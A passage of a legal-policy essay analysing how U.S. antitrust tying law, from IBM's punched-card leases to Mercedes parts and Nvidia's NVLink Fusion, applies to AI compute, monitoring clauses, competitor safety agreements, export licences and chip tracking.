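The choice between Section 3 and the Sherman Act once made a large difference. Judge Orrick (1980), in *In Re Data General Corp. Antitrust Litigation*, an earlier stage of the *Digidyne* dispute, explained that a plaintiff under Section 3 traditionally had to show a tie and either market power or a substantial amount of affected commerce, while the per se rule under the Sherman Act required a tie and both. By 1980, however, the Ninth Circuit had called the two standards "virtually identical", and Orrick concluded that both statutes now required a tie, market power and a substantial amount of affected commerce. Nathan likewise applied the same rule of reason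 to exclusive dealing under either Act. The dealers could therefore keep challenging the contracts under the Sherman Act after their Section 3 claim failed, though Carfax eventually won on the evidence.

A remaining difference is that section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Wang Laboratories, a computer maker, sold software support only to customers who also bought its hardware support, and Systemcare, a competing firm, sued. The trial court ruled for Wang, relying on an earlier decision of the appeals court. In 1997 the full appeals court overruled that decision and held that a contract containing a tie is an agreement even if the buyer accepted the tie unwillingly. A cloud customer who clicks to accept a provider's standard terms can rely on that reasoning.

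Recent suits over online services have met other obstacles. Developers accused Google of forbidding them to combine its maps with competitors' route and place data. In *Dream Big Media Inc. v. Alphabet Inc.* (2025), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit read the terms as forbidding something narrower. It also held that Google could not have forced anybody to accept its terms, because the developers themselves had stated that competitors offered free and accurate map services. The court ruled this way even though the developers alleged that Google had a 90% market share. Cloud customers would face a similar problem, since many companies rent out the same Nvidia chips. They would need to show that something kept them with their provider, such as the cost of moving their data.

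Defining the market is another difficulty. Subspace, a company that sped up internet traffic, accused Amazon's cloud business of keeping it from serving websites that Amazon hosted. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the suit in December 2025 because Subspace had not established a relevant market for its service, but left it free to try again. In *Gamboa v. Apple Inc.* (Lee, 2025), Apple's customers sued under the Sherman Act over a good tied to a service. They complained that Apple keeps other companies' cloud storage from reaching certain files on iPhones, which only its own iCloud can back up. The law firm Proskauer notes that the judge at first dismissed the tying claim.

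### IBM's leases and rented servers

The 1936 case matches a cloud provider more closely than a chip seller in one respect. IBM kept title to the tabulators it rented out and could take them back, much as a cloud provider can switch off its own servers. A company that buys GPUs can rely on patent exhaustion, but IBM's lessees could not, and neither can cloud customers.

In both cases, customers' records made it expensive to change suppliers. Most of IBM's cards were in a format that Remington Rand's machines could not read, so an office with years of punched decks would have had to punch its data again. Cloud customers can copy their data without retyping it, but they may have to pay to move large amounts and rewrite the programs that use it.

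Plaintiffs also have an argument under Section 3 of the Clayton Act, which covers leases of machinery as well as sales. Ordinary cloud access is hard to describe as a lease, because the provider runs the machines on its own premises and may move a customer between them without notice. It is more like the work of the service bureaus, which the 1956 decree regulated separately from IBM's machine rentals. But some AI companies rent thousands of specific servers for several years, with exclusive use, and run their own software on them, while the provider supplies little more than space, power and repairs. Under the dominant-nature test, a court could reasonably call that a lease of machinery. A customer with such a contract would be better off suing under both Section 3 and the Sherman Act, since it could lose the Section 3 claim, as the car dealers did, and still pursue the same tie under the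 Sherman Act.

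## Whether a technical specification can replace an exclusive purchase requirement

IBM lost its goodwill defence because it had no evidence that a written standard for cards would not protect its machines. Stone therefore left later courts the factual question of whether a seller can get the quality or safety it wants from a standard that any supplier may meet. *Tying Arrangements Under the Antitrust Laws*, a law review article, notes that sellers raise essentially the same defence for repair services, spare parts and components of larger systems.

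Courts have usually found that a specification could replace an exclusive purchase requirement. The Supreme Court ruled this way against International Salt in 1947. Two years later, in the petrol station case *Standard Stations*, it wrote that protecting goodwill might require a tie only if specifications for a substitute would be too detailed for the seller to supply in practice. In 1971 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Chicken Delight, a fast-food chain that charged its franchisees no fee but made them buy its cookers, packaging and seasoning mixes at high prices. Any competent firm could have made the packaging to order, and a jury found that specifications would have worked for the cookers and mixes too. The main exception was Carvel, an ice cream chain that won in 1964 because a contract could hardly specify the ice cream's taste and texture.

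### One Mercedes clause, two juries

Mercedes-Benz's American distributor required its roughly 400 dealers to repair cars only with parts that it supplied or that its German parent had approved. Two independent wholesalers sued over this clause, one in Maryland and one in California. In 1987, appeals courts ruled against the distributor in the Maryland case and for it in the California case.

In the Fourth Circuit's *Metrix Warehouse, Inc. v. Daimler-Benz Aktiengesellschaft* (1987), the distributor argued that its exclusive purchase clause protected the quality of repairs. The court replied that the distributor's parent already gave design specifications to the West German companies that made over half of the fast-selling parts, such as filters, hoses and belts. The distributor said that a specification could not replace inspection, since its parent rejected 47,000 shipments a year. But the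 distributor bought a fifth of its parts from the manufacturers' American outlets without that inspection, and Metrix bought identical parts there. The distributor also feared that dealers would claim warranty payments on other companies' parts, but it had not shown that stamping or numbering its own parts would not prevent this. There was evidence that it had enforced the clause only after losing many sales to independents.

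The distributor relied on *Pick v. General Motors*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld a similar clause in the same year as the IBM ruling. The Fourth Circuit explained that the Court had only accepted a finding that General Motors' clause did not substantially lessen competition, and had not created an exception for cars.

The California jury found that the distributor had a business justification for the tie, which would otherwise have been unlawful. The judge had told the jurors that the distributor had to prove the clause was the only way to assure the cars' safety and quality. According to the Ninth Circuit's *The Mozart Company v. Mercedes-Benz of North America, Inc* (1987), about 80% of the parts came through the German parent, which made half of those itself. It tested samples of the rest after their manufacturers had inspected them, and it rejected the whole lot if one sample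 was bad. Witnesses said that dealers could not repeat these tests, and there was evidence that inspecting every independent's parts would have cost too much. The court accepted that Mercedes could have handed out its specifications, but held that this alone did not defeat the defence.

The court also distrusted specifications because they leave room for free-riding. A dealer who fits cheap parts keeps the whole saving, while every Mercedes dealer shares the damage to the brand. A written standard does not stop this unless somebody checks the parts, and checking may cost more than the tie.

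The two cases came out differently because of inspection. Written specifications existed in both, and the parties disputed whether anyone except Mercedes could check parts against them at an affordable cost. Each appeals court asked only whether a reasonable jury could have reached its verdict, so *Mozart* does not establish that specifications were inadequate for car parts. The Maryland verdict seems the better one, because a company that sells a fifth of its parts without its parent's inspection has trouble arguing that the inspection is essential.

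In *Mozart*, the Ninth Circuit also held, for the western states, that a justification that defeats a Sherman Act claim defeats a Section 3 claim as well, a point Stone had left open. Under the per se rule, the seller must show that no less restrictive means would work, whereas under the rule of reason the plaintiff must prove that one would, as Epic failed to do against Apple. A vendor whose tie concerns platform software therefore has an easier defense than one that ties switches to chips.

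The free-riding argument is weaker for most buyers of compute than for car dealers. A company that trains models on its own cluster suffers the effects of a bad network itself, much as an office that used bad punched cards ended up with errors in its own accounts. A cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs is more like a dealer, since its customers may blame Nvidia for faults in another maker's equipment.

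### What a specification for a cluster contains

Power and cooling are the easiest parts to specify, because an engineer can state the voltage, current, coolant temperature and flow that a rack needs, and anyone with the right instruments can check them. Outside companies already supply much of this equipment for Nvidia's racks. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) shows power shelves, copper busbars, cold plates and coolant couplings from a range of partners, all built around a shared rack design called MGX. Nvidia evidently trusts a standard for this equipment, even though cooling failures can wreck expensive chips.

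Firmware integrity means that the low-level software on each chip, network card and power controller is what its maker released. A specification can require each device to measure its firmware at start-up and sign the result with a key built into the hardware, so that the operator can compare it with the maker's published values. SPDM, an existing industry protocol, defines messages for this exchange. The Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre designs, runs a scheme in which approved outside laboratories review manufacturers' firmware. Usually only the maker can write and sign firmware for its own chip, but other companies can check it.

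Security covers encryption, building access, separation between customers and records of who did what. Cloud providers already show business customers independent auditors' reports on most of these points, which is good evidence that a purchaser can rely on a standard without buying the seller's own security products.

The interconnect is the hardest part to cover with a specification. Nvidia's fifth-generation NVLink gives each of the 72 GPUs in a rack 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, or about 130 terabytes a second for the whole rack. Eighteen switch chips carry this traffic and do some of the arithmetic when GPUs combine their results. A specification could state the required bandwidth and the permitted delay, but another company's switch would also have to use NVLink's signals, which Nvidia keeps proprietary. Punched cards did not raise this problem because anyone could measure a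 card.

### Open standards and Nvidia's terms

Two industry groups released the first full versions of their specifications for this kind of equipment in 2025. Ultra Ethernet adapts ordinary Ethernet to the heavy traffic between racks, and UALink defines fast links between accelerators inside a rack. According to a calculation in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*, four UALink links together carry 800 gigabytes a second. A chip would need nine links to match the 1.8 terabytes a second of fifth-generation NVLink, and UALink's design allows that many. AMD planned its 72-accelerator Helios rack to carry UALink's protocol over Ethernet switches.

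UALink gives makers of rival accelerators a way to build a rack without Nvidia. Nvidia competes for the same companies with NVLink Fusion, which lets outside chips join an NVLink rack. UALink does not help a customer who has already chosen Nvidia's GPUs, because those GPUs do not use it.

When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, partners could replace its general-purpose processor (CPU) or its GPU with a custom chip, but not both. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* reported that every node had to contain some Nvidia silicon and judged that the limit came from licensing, since the CPU plays no part in fifth-generation NVLink. XPU.pub, a site about processors, drew a similar inference. Nvidia also did not license others to build that generation of NVLink, and accelerator makers have to put a small Nvidia chip, or chiplet, in their products. TechRadar's *Samsung will help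 Nvidia build custom non-x86 CPU and XPU*, relaying another outlet, described these as strict restrictions that left Nvidia in control of the communication controllers.

Other parts were more open than they first appeared. The Next Platform presumed in May 2025 that partners would also have to take Nvidia's networking and management software, though it said this was unclear. Three months later, Nvidia's slides listed the network cards and the switches between racks as either Nvidia's or custom. Only the NVLink chiplet and the NVLink switches were always Nvidia's. The chiplet connects to the partner's accelerator through an open standard, UCIe.

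Under the test in the section on use conditions, the 2025 rule was a purchase condition for a company with its own accelerator and CPU, because the company could have done the same work in an NVLink rack by replacing its CPU with Nvidia's. The chiplet and the CPU are both goods, so Section 3 could apply. A plaintiff would still have to show that Nvidia has market power over such links, which is harder now that UALink and Ethernet offer alternatives. The rule for custom CPUs is easier to defend, because a CPU maker that wants to connect to Nvidia's GPUs will be using them anyway.

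Nvidia could answer that it began with combinations it knew how to support. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) quotes Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, calling the two combinations "a starting point". The rule seems to have loosened since. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* said custom accelerators could connect to Nvidia's CPUs or to "other ecosystem CPUs". Such a change would fit *Jerrold*, which excused a tie only while a new business needed it. But Nvidia's public pages do not give the licence terms, so it is unclear whether a partner may now use no Nvidia processor at all.

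Recent partners have adopted much more than NVLink. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that d-Matrix, which makes chips for running models, would connect its accelerators with NVLink and also planned to use Nvidia's CPUs, network cards and Ethernet switches. In November, Nvidia added Rebellions, a Korean chip maker that will use NVLink Fusion and the MGX rack design. These choices do not show that Nvidia required them, because a start-up may prefer to buy a proven set of parts from one supplier.

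NVLink Fusion also weakens a quality argument that Nvidia might make for a tie. The 2025 NVLink Fusion slides describe tools for diagnosing faults in partners' accelerators and testing the links across a whole rack. If Nvidia can allow another company's accelerator in the most delicate part of its system and test the result, it will struggle to claim that nobody can specify and test a switch for use between racks.

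### Two drafts of a safety clause

Suppose that a compute vendor wants its customers to detect dangerous uses of its chips, such as attempts to break into other people's networks. It could write an exclusive clause:

> Customers must use our monitoring service.

Or it could write a standard clause:

> Customers must have monitoring that meets this published standard, checked by any qualified auditor.

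Monitoring is probably a separate product under *Jefferson Parish*, because companies already buy security monitoring from specialists. The exclusive clause requires customers to take the vendor's monitoring to get the chips. Unlike IBM's lease, it does not shut out rivals completely, since a customer could run a second monitor and a rival could sell to users of other vendors' chips. But few customers would pay for two monitors. If the vendor had market power over its chips and the clause affected enough sales, a plaintiff could bring a tying claim under the Sherman Act. Section 3 of the Clayton Act would probably not apply, because monitoring is a service.

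The vendor would then have to prove that no standard would work. *Mozart* would be its best precedent. A customer who skimps on monitoring keeps the saving, while most of the harm falls on the victims of an attack and on the vendor's reputation. A customer with something to hide wants a weak monitor. This is a stronger case of free-riding than using cheap oil filters. The vendor would still need evidence that independent monitors miss misuse that its own service catches, and that auditors could not tell the good monitors from the bad.

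A clause that sets a technical standard for monitoring is closer to what the Court allowed in 1936, when it said IBM could make its leases conditional on the use of cards that met its specifications. The customer may buy a monitor from the vendor or a rival, or build its own, so the clause does not exclude competitors that meet the standard. It also serves the safety aim more directly than the exclusive clause, which a customer could satisfy by buying the vendor's service and leaving it switched off.

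A real specification would have to state which events the monitor records, how long the customer keeps the records, how quickly it reports an incident and what qualifies an auditor. The vendor should also promise the same chip prices and delivery dates whichever monitor the customer chooses. Otherwise the vendor could bring back the exclusive requirement through a discount, which the 1935 decree forbade IBM to do with cards.

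Shops that accept payment cards already have contracts that require them to meet a published security standard, PCI DSS, but not to buy security products from Visa or Mastercard. The largest shops undergo a yearly assessment, for which they can choose from many approved firms.

A cloud provider may need neither a technical specification nor an exclusive purchase requirement, because it can watch its own machines for signs of abuse as part of running them, without selling the customer anything. The choice between the two matters most for chips on the customer's own premises and for monitoring that requires access inside the customer's software.

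### Hidden faults, audit costs and rigged standards

IBM's lawyers argued that a bad card could cause errors that nobody traced to it. Monitoring has a worse version of this problem, because a monitor that misses every attack produces the same clean records as one with no attacks to find. Cards could be tested before anyone used them, as IBM did with its speck detector. An auditor can similarly test a monitor by planting harmless imitations of forbidden activity and counting how many it reports.

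The number of tests depends on how reliable the monitor must be. If a monitor misses a fraction *q* of cases, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent tests is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A monitor that misses one case in ten has about a 4% chance of passing 30 tests in a row, so 30 straight passes are good evidence that it does better than that. The auditor needs about 300 straight passes to be similarly confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. These figures assume that the planted cases resemble real ones, but a skilled attacker will try something the auditor did not think of. Neither a technical specification nor an exclusive purchase requirement solves that problem, since the vendor's own service faces the same attackers.

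Publishing a standard that contains detection rules might help people evade it. The objection is fair, and it resembles the *Standard Stations* exception for specifications that a seller cannot practicably supply. The standard can instead state results, such as the share of planted cases that a monitor must catch, while the auditors keep the test cases secret.

The cost of audits can also act like IBM's surcharge on the government. Suppose the vendor's monitoring costs $100,000 a year, a rival's costs $80,000 and an audit costs $40,000. If only the rival's customers need an audit, they pay $120,000 in total, and the rival would have to cut its price below $60,000 to win the sale. The vendor can avoid this by submitting its own service to the same audit, so that both services cost $40,000 more. Certifying each monitoring product once would cost even less. If 100 customers shared the $40,000,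 each would pay $400, plus a smaller sum to check that the product was installed properly. Small shops that take payment cards can often complete a questionnaire instead of hiring an assessor, and small users of compute could do the same.

Cheap checks can miss problems, and a customer that pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one. The Ninth Circuit worried in *Mozart* that approved parts suppliers would come under similar pressure to cut corners. Formal assessments can fail too. Target, an American retailer, said it had passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, a few weeks before thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. A vendor could reduce the risk by retesting a sample of customers itself and refusing certificates from auditors whose clients fail the retest, while still letting customers choose their monitor.

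The most serious objection is that a seller can write a specification that only it can meet, which is why the 1956 decree forbade IBM to set unnecessary specifications for cards. "Accelerators must connect through an NVLink switch" is worded as a specification but is in effect an exclusive requirement. The same is true of a monitoring standard that depends on chip data available only to the vendor's own software. A vendor that adopts the standard clause would therefore have to give rival monitoring services the same access to the chip as its own.

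A specification that only one vendor currently meets may still reflect a real technical need. In August 2026 NVIDIA described custom memory for NVLink Fusion partners that it said provides up to 30% more bandwidth than the industry's standard memory and uses 15% less power. It estimated that the power saving would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a one-gigawatt data centre. That is a gain of about 3%, since such a site could power 500,000 accelerators at the 2,000 watts each that NVIDIA assumed. A customer short of electricity might reasonably want that. The test is whether the customer's work needs the stated performance or the vendor chose the number because its own product reaches it.

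A lack of rivals does not prove that a standard is too hard for them to meet. Justice Stone noted that Remington Rand did not test its cards electrically because its agreement with IBM kept it from selling them for IBM's machines. The market for aircraft parts shows that lifting such a ban may not be enough. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Aerotec Int'l, Inc. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2016), other companies may make replacement parts for Honeywell's auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft's electricity on the ground, if the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. Yet almost all the parts on sale are Honeywell's own, largely because the designs are proprietary. A standard for AI compute could also leave one supplier with almost all the sales if it specifies what rival products must do but not the interface they need to work.

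## Terms agreed between rivals or required by governments

IBM's leases restricted its customers, and on March 4, 1931, its subsidiary, the Tabulating Machine Company, also made an agreement with Remington Rand, IBM's only competitor. The government challenged the leases under Section 3 of the Clayton Act and the agreement under the Sherman Act. A company that adopts a restriction alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the two agree to adopt it, they remove that risk, so courts treat such agreements more severely.

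### What IBM and Remington Rand promised each other

Woolsey quoted two promises from the agreement's "Cards" section. Each company would do its utmost to sell its own cards to the users of its own machines, and would not encourage its lessees to buy anyone else's. Each also promised not to solicit card business from users of the other's machines in the United States or Canada, unless a user had machines of both makes. The drafters probably saw a legal risk, because they qualified the promise about other companies' cards with the words "so far as they may lawfully do so".

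Woolsey thought the promises made no sense unless the companies would otherwise have competed for card sales, and the agreed facts support him. IBM's 45-column machines could already run Remington Rand's cards. Cards for those machines made up 28% of IBM's card sales, or about 840 million a year, which was more than Remington Rand's whole output. Remington Rand would still have had to test its cards for electrical faults, but the potential sales were large enough to justify the expense.

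IBM defended its lease clause up to the Supreme Court, but it gave up its agreement with a competitor without a trial, consenting to an order on the Sherman Act charges regardless of how the lease case ended. That part of the 1935 decree, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, barred IBM from agreeing with a competitor to refuse to sell machines, to fix prices or lease terms, or to require lessees to buy its cards. It also barred IBM from letting a competitor restrict its freedom to sell cards for other companies' machines.

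Woolsey did not quote a promise to use tying leases, but the ban on such promises is good evidence that the agreement contained one. No court ruled on it.

### Why safety did not excuse the engineers

Suppose four cloud companies, worried about customers who use rented chips to attack other people's networks, agree to turn away anyone who will not describe their work. Each company could probably adopt that rule alone, because the Supreme Court recognized a freedom to choose customers in *Colgate*. Once the companies agree on the rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies. Similar terms do not prove an agreement, because companies may read and copy one another's published policies, so a plaintiff would need evidence that they had settled the terms together.

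The companies would say they acted for safety. The Supreme Court considered such an argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could then try another engineer, but could not compare prices beforehand. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would skimp on their designs and endanger the public.

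Justice Stevens replied that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition and does not let a defendant argue that competition is itself harmful. He added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, though he said professional rules that help competition work might be lawful.

This is a serious obstacle for some AI safety proposals. Many people argue that AI developers neglect safety because they are racing one another. If the developers agreed to slow down for that reason, their defence would be that competition is dangerous, as the engineers argued. An agreement to share evidence about customers who had attacked networks would be easier to defend, because each provider could use the evidence to offer a more secure service and still decide for itself whom to serve.

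*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to get developers to stop work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities. Developers could pause individually under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, hire the same auditor on terms that required a pause, or obey a law. Alaga and Schuett recognized that antitrust law might stand in the way. Developers would face much more legal risk if they agreed among themselves to pause, and hiring a common auditor might not reduce that risk. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), an appeals court found that toy makers had conspired even though each had dealt separately with the same retailer, because each had agreed to restrict sales to warehouse clubs on the understanding that the others would too.

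At least one court has been less strict about social aims. The government sued MIT and the Ivy League universities over their agreement to give scholarships only to students who needed them. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), an appeals court told the trial judge to look more carefully at MIT's claim that the agreement opened its courses to more poor students. But MIT could describe that benefit as a wider choice for students. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again refused to relax antitrust law for the sake of an organization's social goals.

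### Standards bodies and the protection they have

Competitors often write safety standards together, and the law allows it if they do not use the standard to exclude a rival. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an official of a company that made boiler safety cut-offs helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the committee's chairman arranged an official letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's competing product was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies paid for 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic electrical conduit. They won by four votes, and the Court upheld the verdict against them. It said that private standards can benefit buyers when the standards body's procedures keep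 members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

A body that wrote a monitoring standard for AI compute would need open membership, balanced voting and an appeals process. Under a 2004 statute, courts judge standards organizations by the rule of reason, and an organization that notifies the government of its work pays actual rather than triple damages if it loses an antitrust suit. That limit does not cover competitors who take part and stand to gain from the standard, so a chip maker on the committee would bear more risk than the organization.

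No federal statute appears to specifically exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law, and there is now less general guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In early 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The agencies also said in a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 statute exempted such sharing, but Congress let it lapse for some weeks in 2025 and then revived it only for short periods.

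The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a stronger defence. Companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government and reviewed by the Attorney General have an antitrust defence for what they do under it. The President's officials used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. They could in principle use it for AI if they found that the agreement served national defence.

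Competitors may also jointly lobby the government for a rule they cannot impose themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not apply to a joint campaign by railways for laws against trucking companies. The same protection covers lobbying against a rule. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill to track AI chips. Its members were free to lobby together against tracking, but the protection would not have covered an agreement among them not to build it into their chips.

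### Conditions in export licences

Governments already dictate many terms for chips exported from the United States. The Commerce Department used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since January 15, 2026, it has reviewed some applications case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

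The rule covers chips below two technical limits, and Nvidia's H200 is the main example. One limit is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which is roughly trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

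An exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must obtain a description of how the buyer checks its own customers and list the intended remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to a user not disclosed in the application, unless the Bureau approves.

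An exporter must accept these use conditions to get the licence. The Bureau also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment. Any qualified laboratory with no financial stake in the deal may run the test, so the rule does not favour one supplier.

The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and the processing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product. A Chinese customer who waits longer because of these conditions has no plausible antitrust complaint. But the conditions give Nvidia no reason to supply American customers who buy its switches ahead of those who don't, as rivals allege it does.

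### Customer checks for clouds and tracking for chips

American cloud companies have no comparable general duty to identify their foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule imposing one, and the department proposed it in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud companies to collect the names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule.

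Export controls generally do not treat renting a chip over the internet as an export, so a Chinese company barred from buying a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the licensing system to such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but did not include it among the three chip bills in its final version of the annual defence bill.

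The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, concerns hardware that has already left the country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits at the approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options range from statements by the company to location signals sent by the chip.

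Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to move the evidence. This is a sound criticism of scheduled audits, but the department could inspect without notice.

A location signal does not depend on a visit. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

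300 × *t*/2 = 150*t* kilometres

from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000. Relaying the message from China would only make the reply slower, unless somebody had extracted the key. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can cause one.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8, 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that Congress was on course to pass the chip measures within days. The measures also include the AI Overwatch Act, which is meant to block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Commerce already presumes it will refuse such sales, but could change that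 policy without Congress.

### Where a legal duty stops protecting a vendor

A vendor that imposes a term because a federal law requires it has a strong defense to an antitrust suit, since it could not obey both that law and antitrust law. Courts do not extend this defense to everything a regulated company does. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an electricity company had unlawfully refused to supply towns that wanted to run their own power systems, even though a federal agency regulated the company.

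If the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department accepts any tracking method that meets a published standard, Nvidia could refuse to export chips to a buyer who rejects tracking. If it also required buyers to pay for its own tracking service even though a rival's met the standard, that would be Nvidia's choice, and ordinary tying law would apply. The bill's tracking requirement would not justify the same condition on chips that stay in the United States, because the bill covers exports.

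Informal encouragement gives even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling argued that federal officials had known of and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorized. The largest cloud providers would face the same problem if they agreed among themselves to turn away a customer after a Commerce official phoned to ask them to. State governments can authorize private restraints on competition, but under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) a state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise it.

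### The smuggling investigations

Unlike a seller's contract, export controls still apply after a chip changes hands, so prosecutors can charge a later holder who never promised the seller anything. They still have to find out where the chips went. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain.

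Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and then returned, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he admitted that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The admission is more credible because Nvidia has argued for looser export controls.

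Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang testified that Nvidia got the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia's inspectors could visit a customer and become suspicious without learning whether it had broken the rules. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but unlike IBM it did not own the machines it had already supplied.

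The official inquiry has also been slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel wrote to the agents, who declined to meet him. Some officials considered his approach improper and worried that it might compromise the investigation. Commerce then suspended its work at the request of the Justice Department, which is now running a criminal inquiry. This sequence does not prove that his message caused the suspension.

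On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced new charges against three defendants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). One is Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). The other two are former officials of an American server maker. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that each faces counts of conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, in a case involving more than 1,000 servers.

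No court has yet found that the three did what prosecutors allege. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and it denies wrongdoing. ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that prosecutors subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness and not as a subject of the investigation.

If each of 1,000 servers held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the case would involve about 8,000 chips, less than 2% of the estimated total. Other prosecutions would raise that share, but the gap suggests that investigators find only a small part of the traffic. Location signals might help them find more, because a chip that stopped sending them would draw attention. But its owner may only have switched it off or removed it for repair, so someone would still have to open the server and check.
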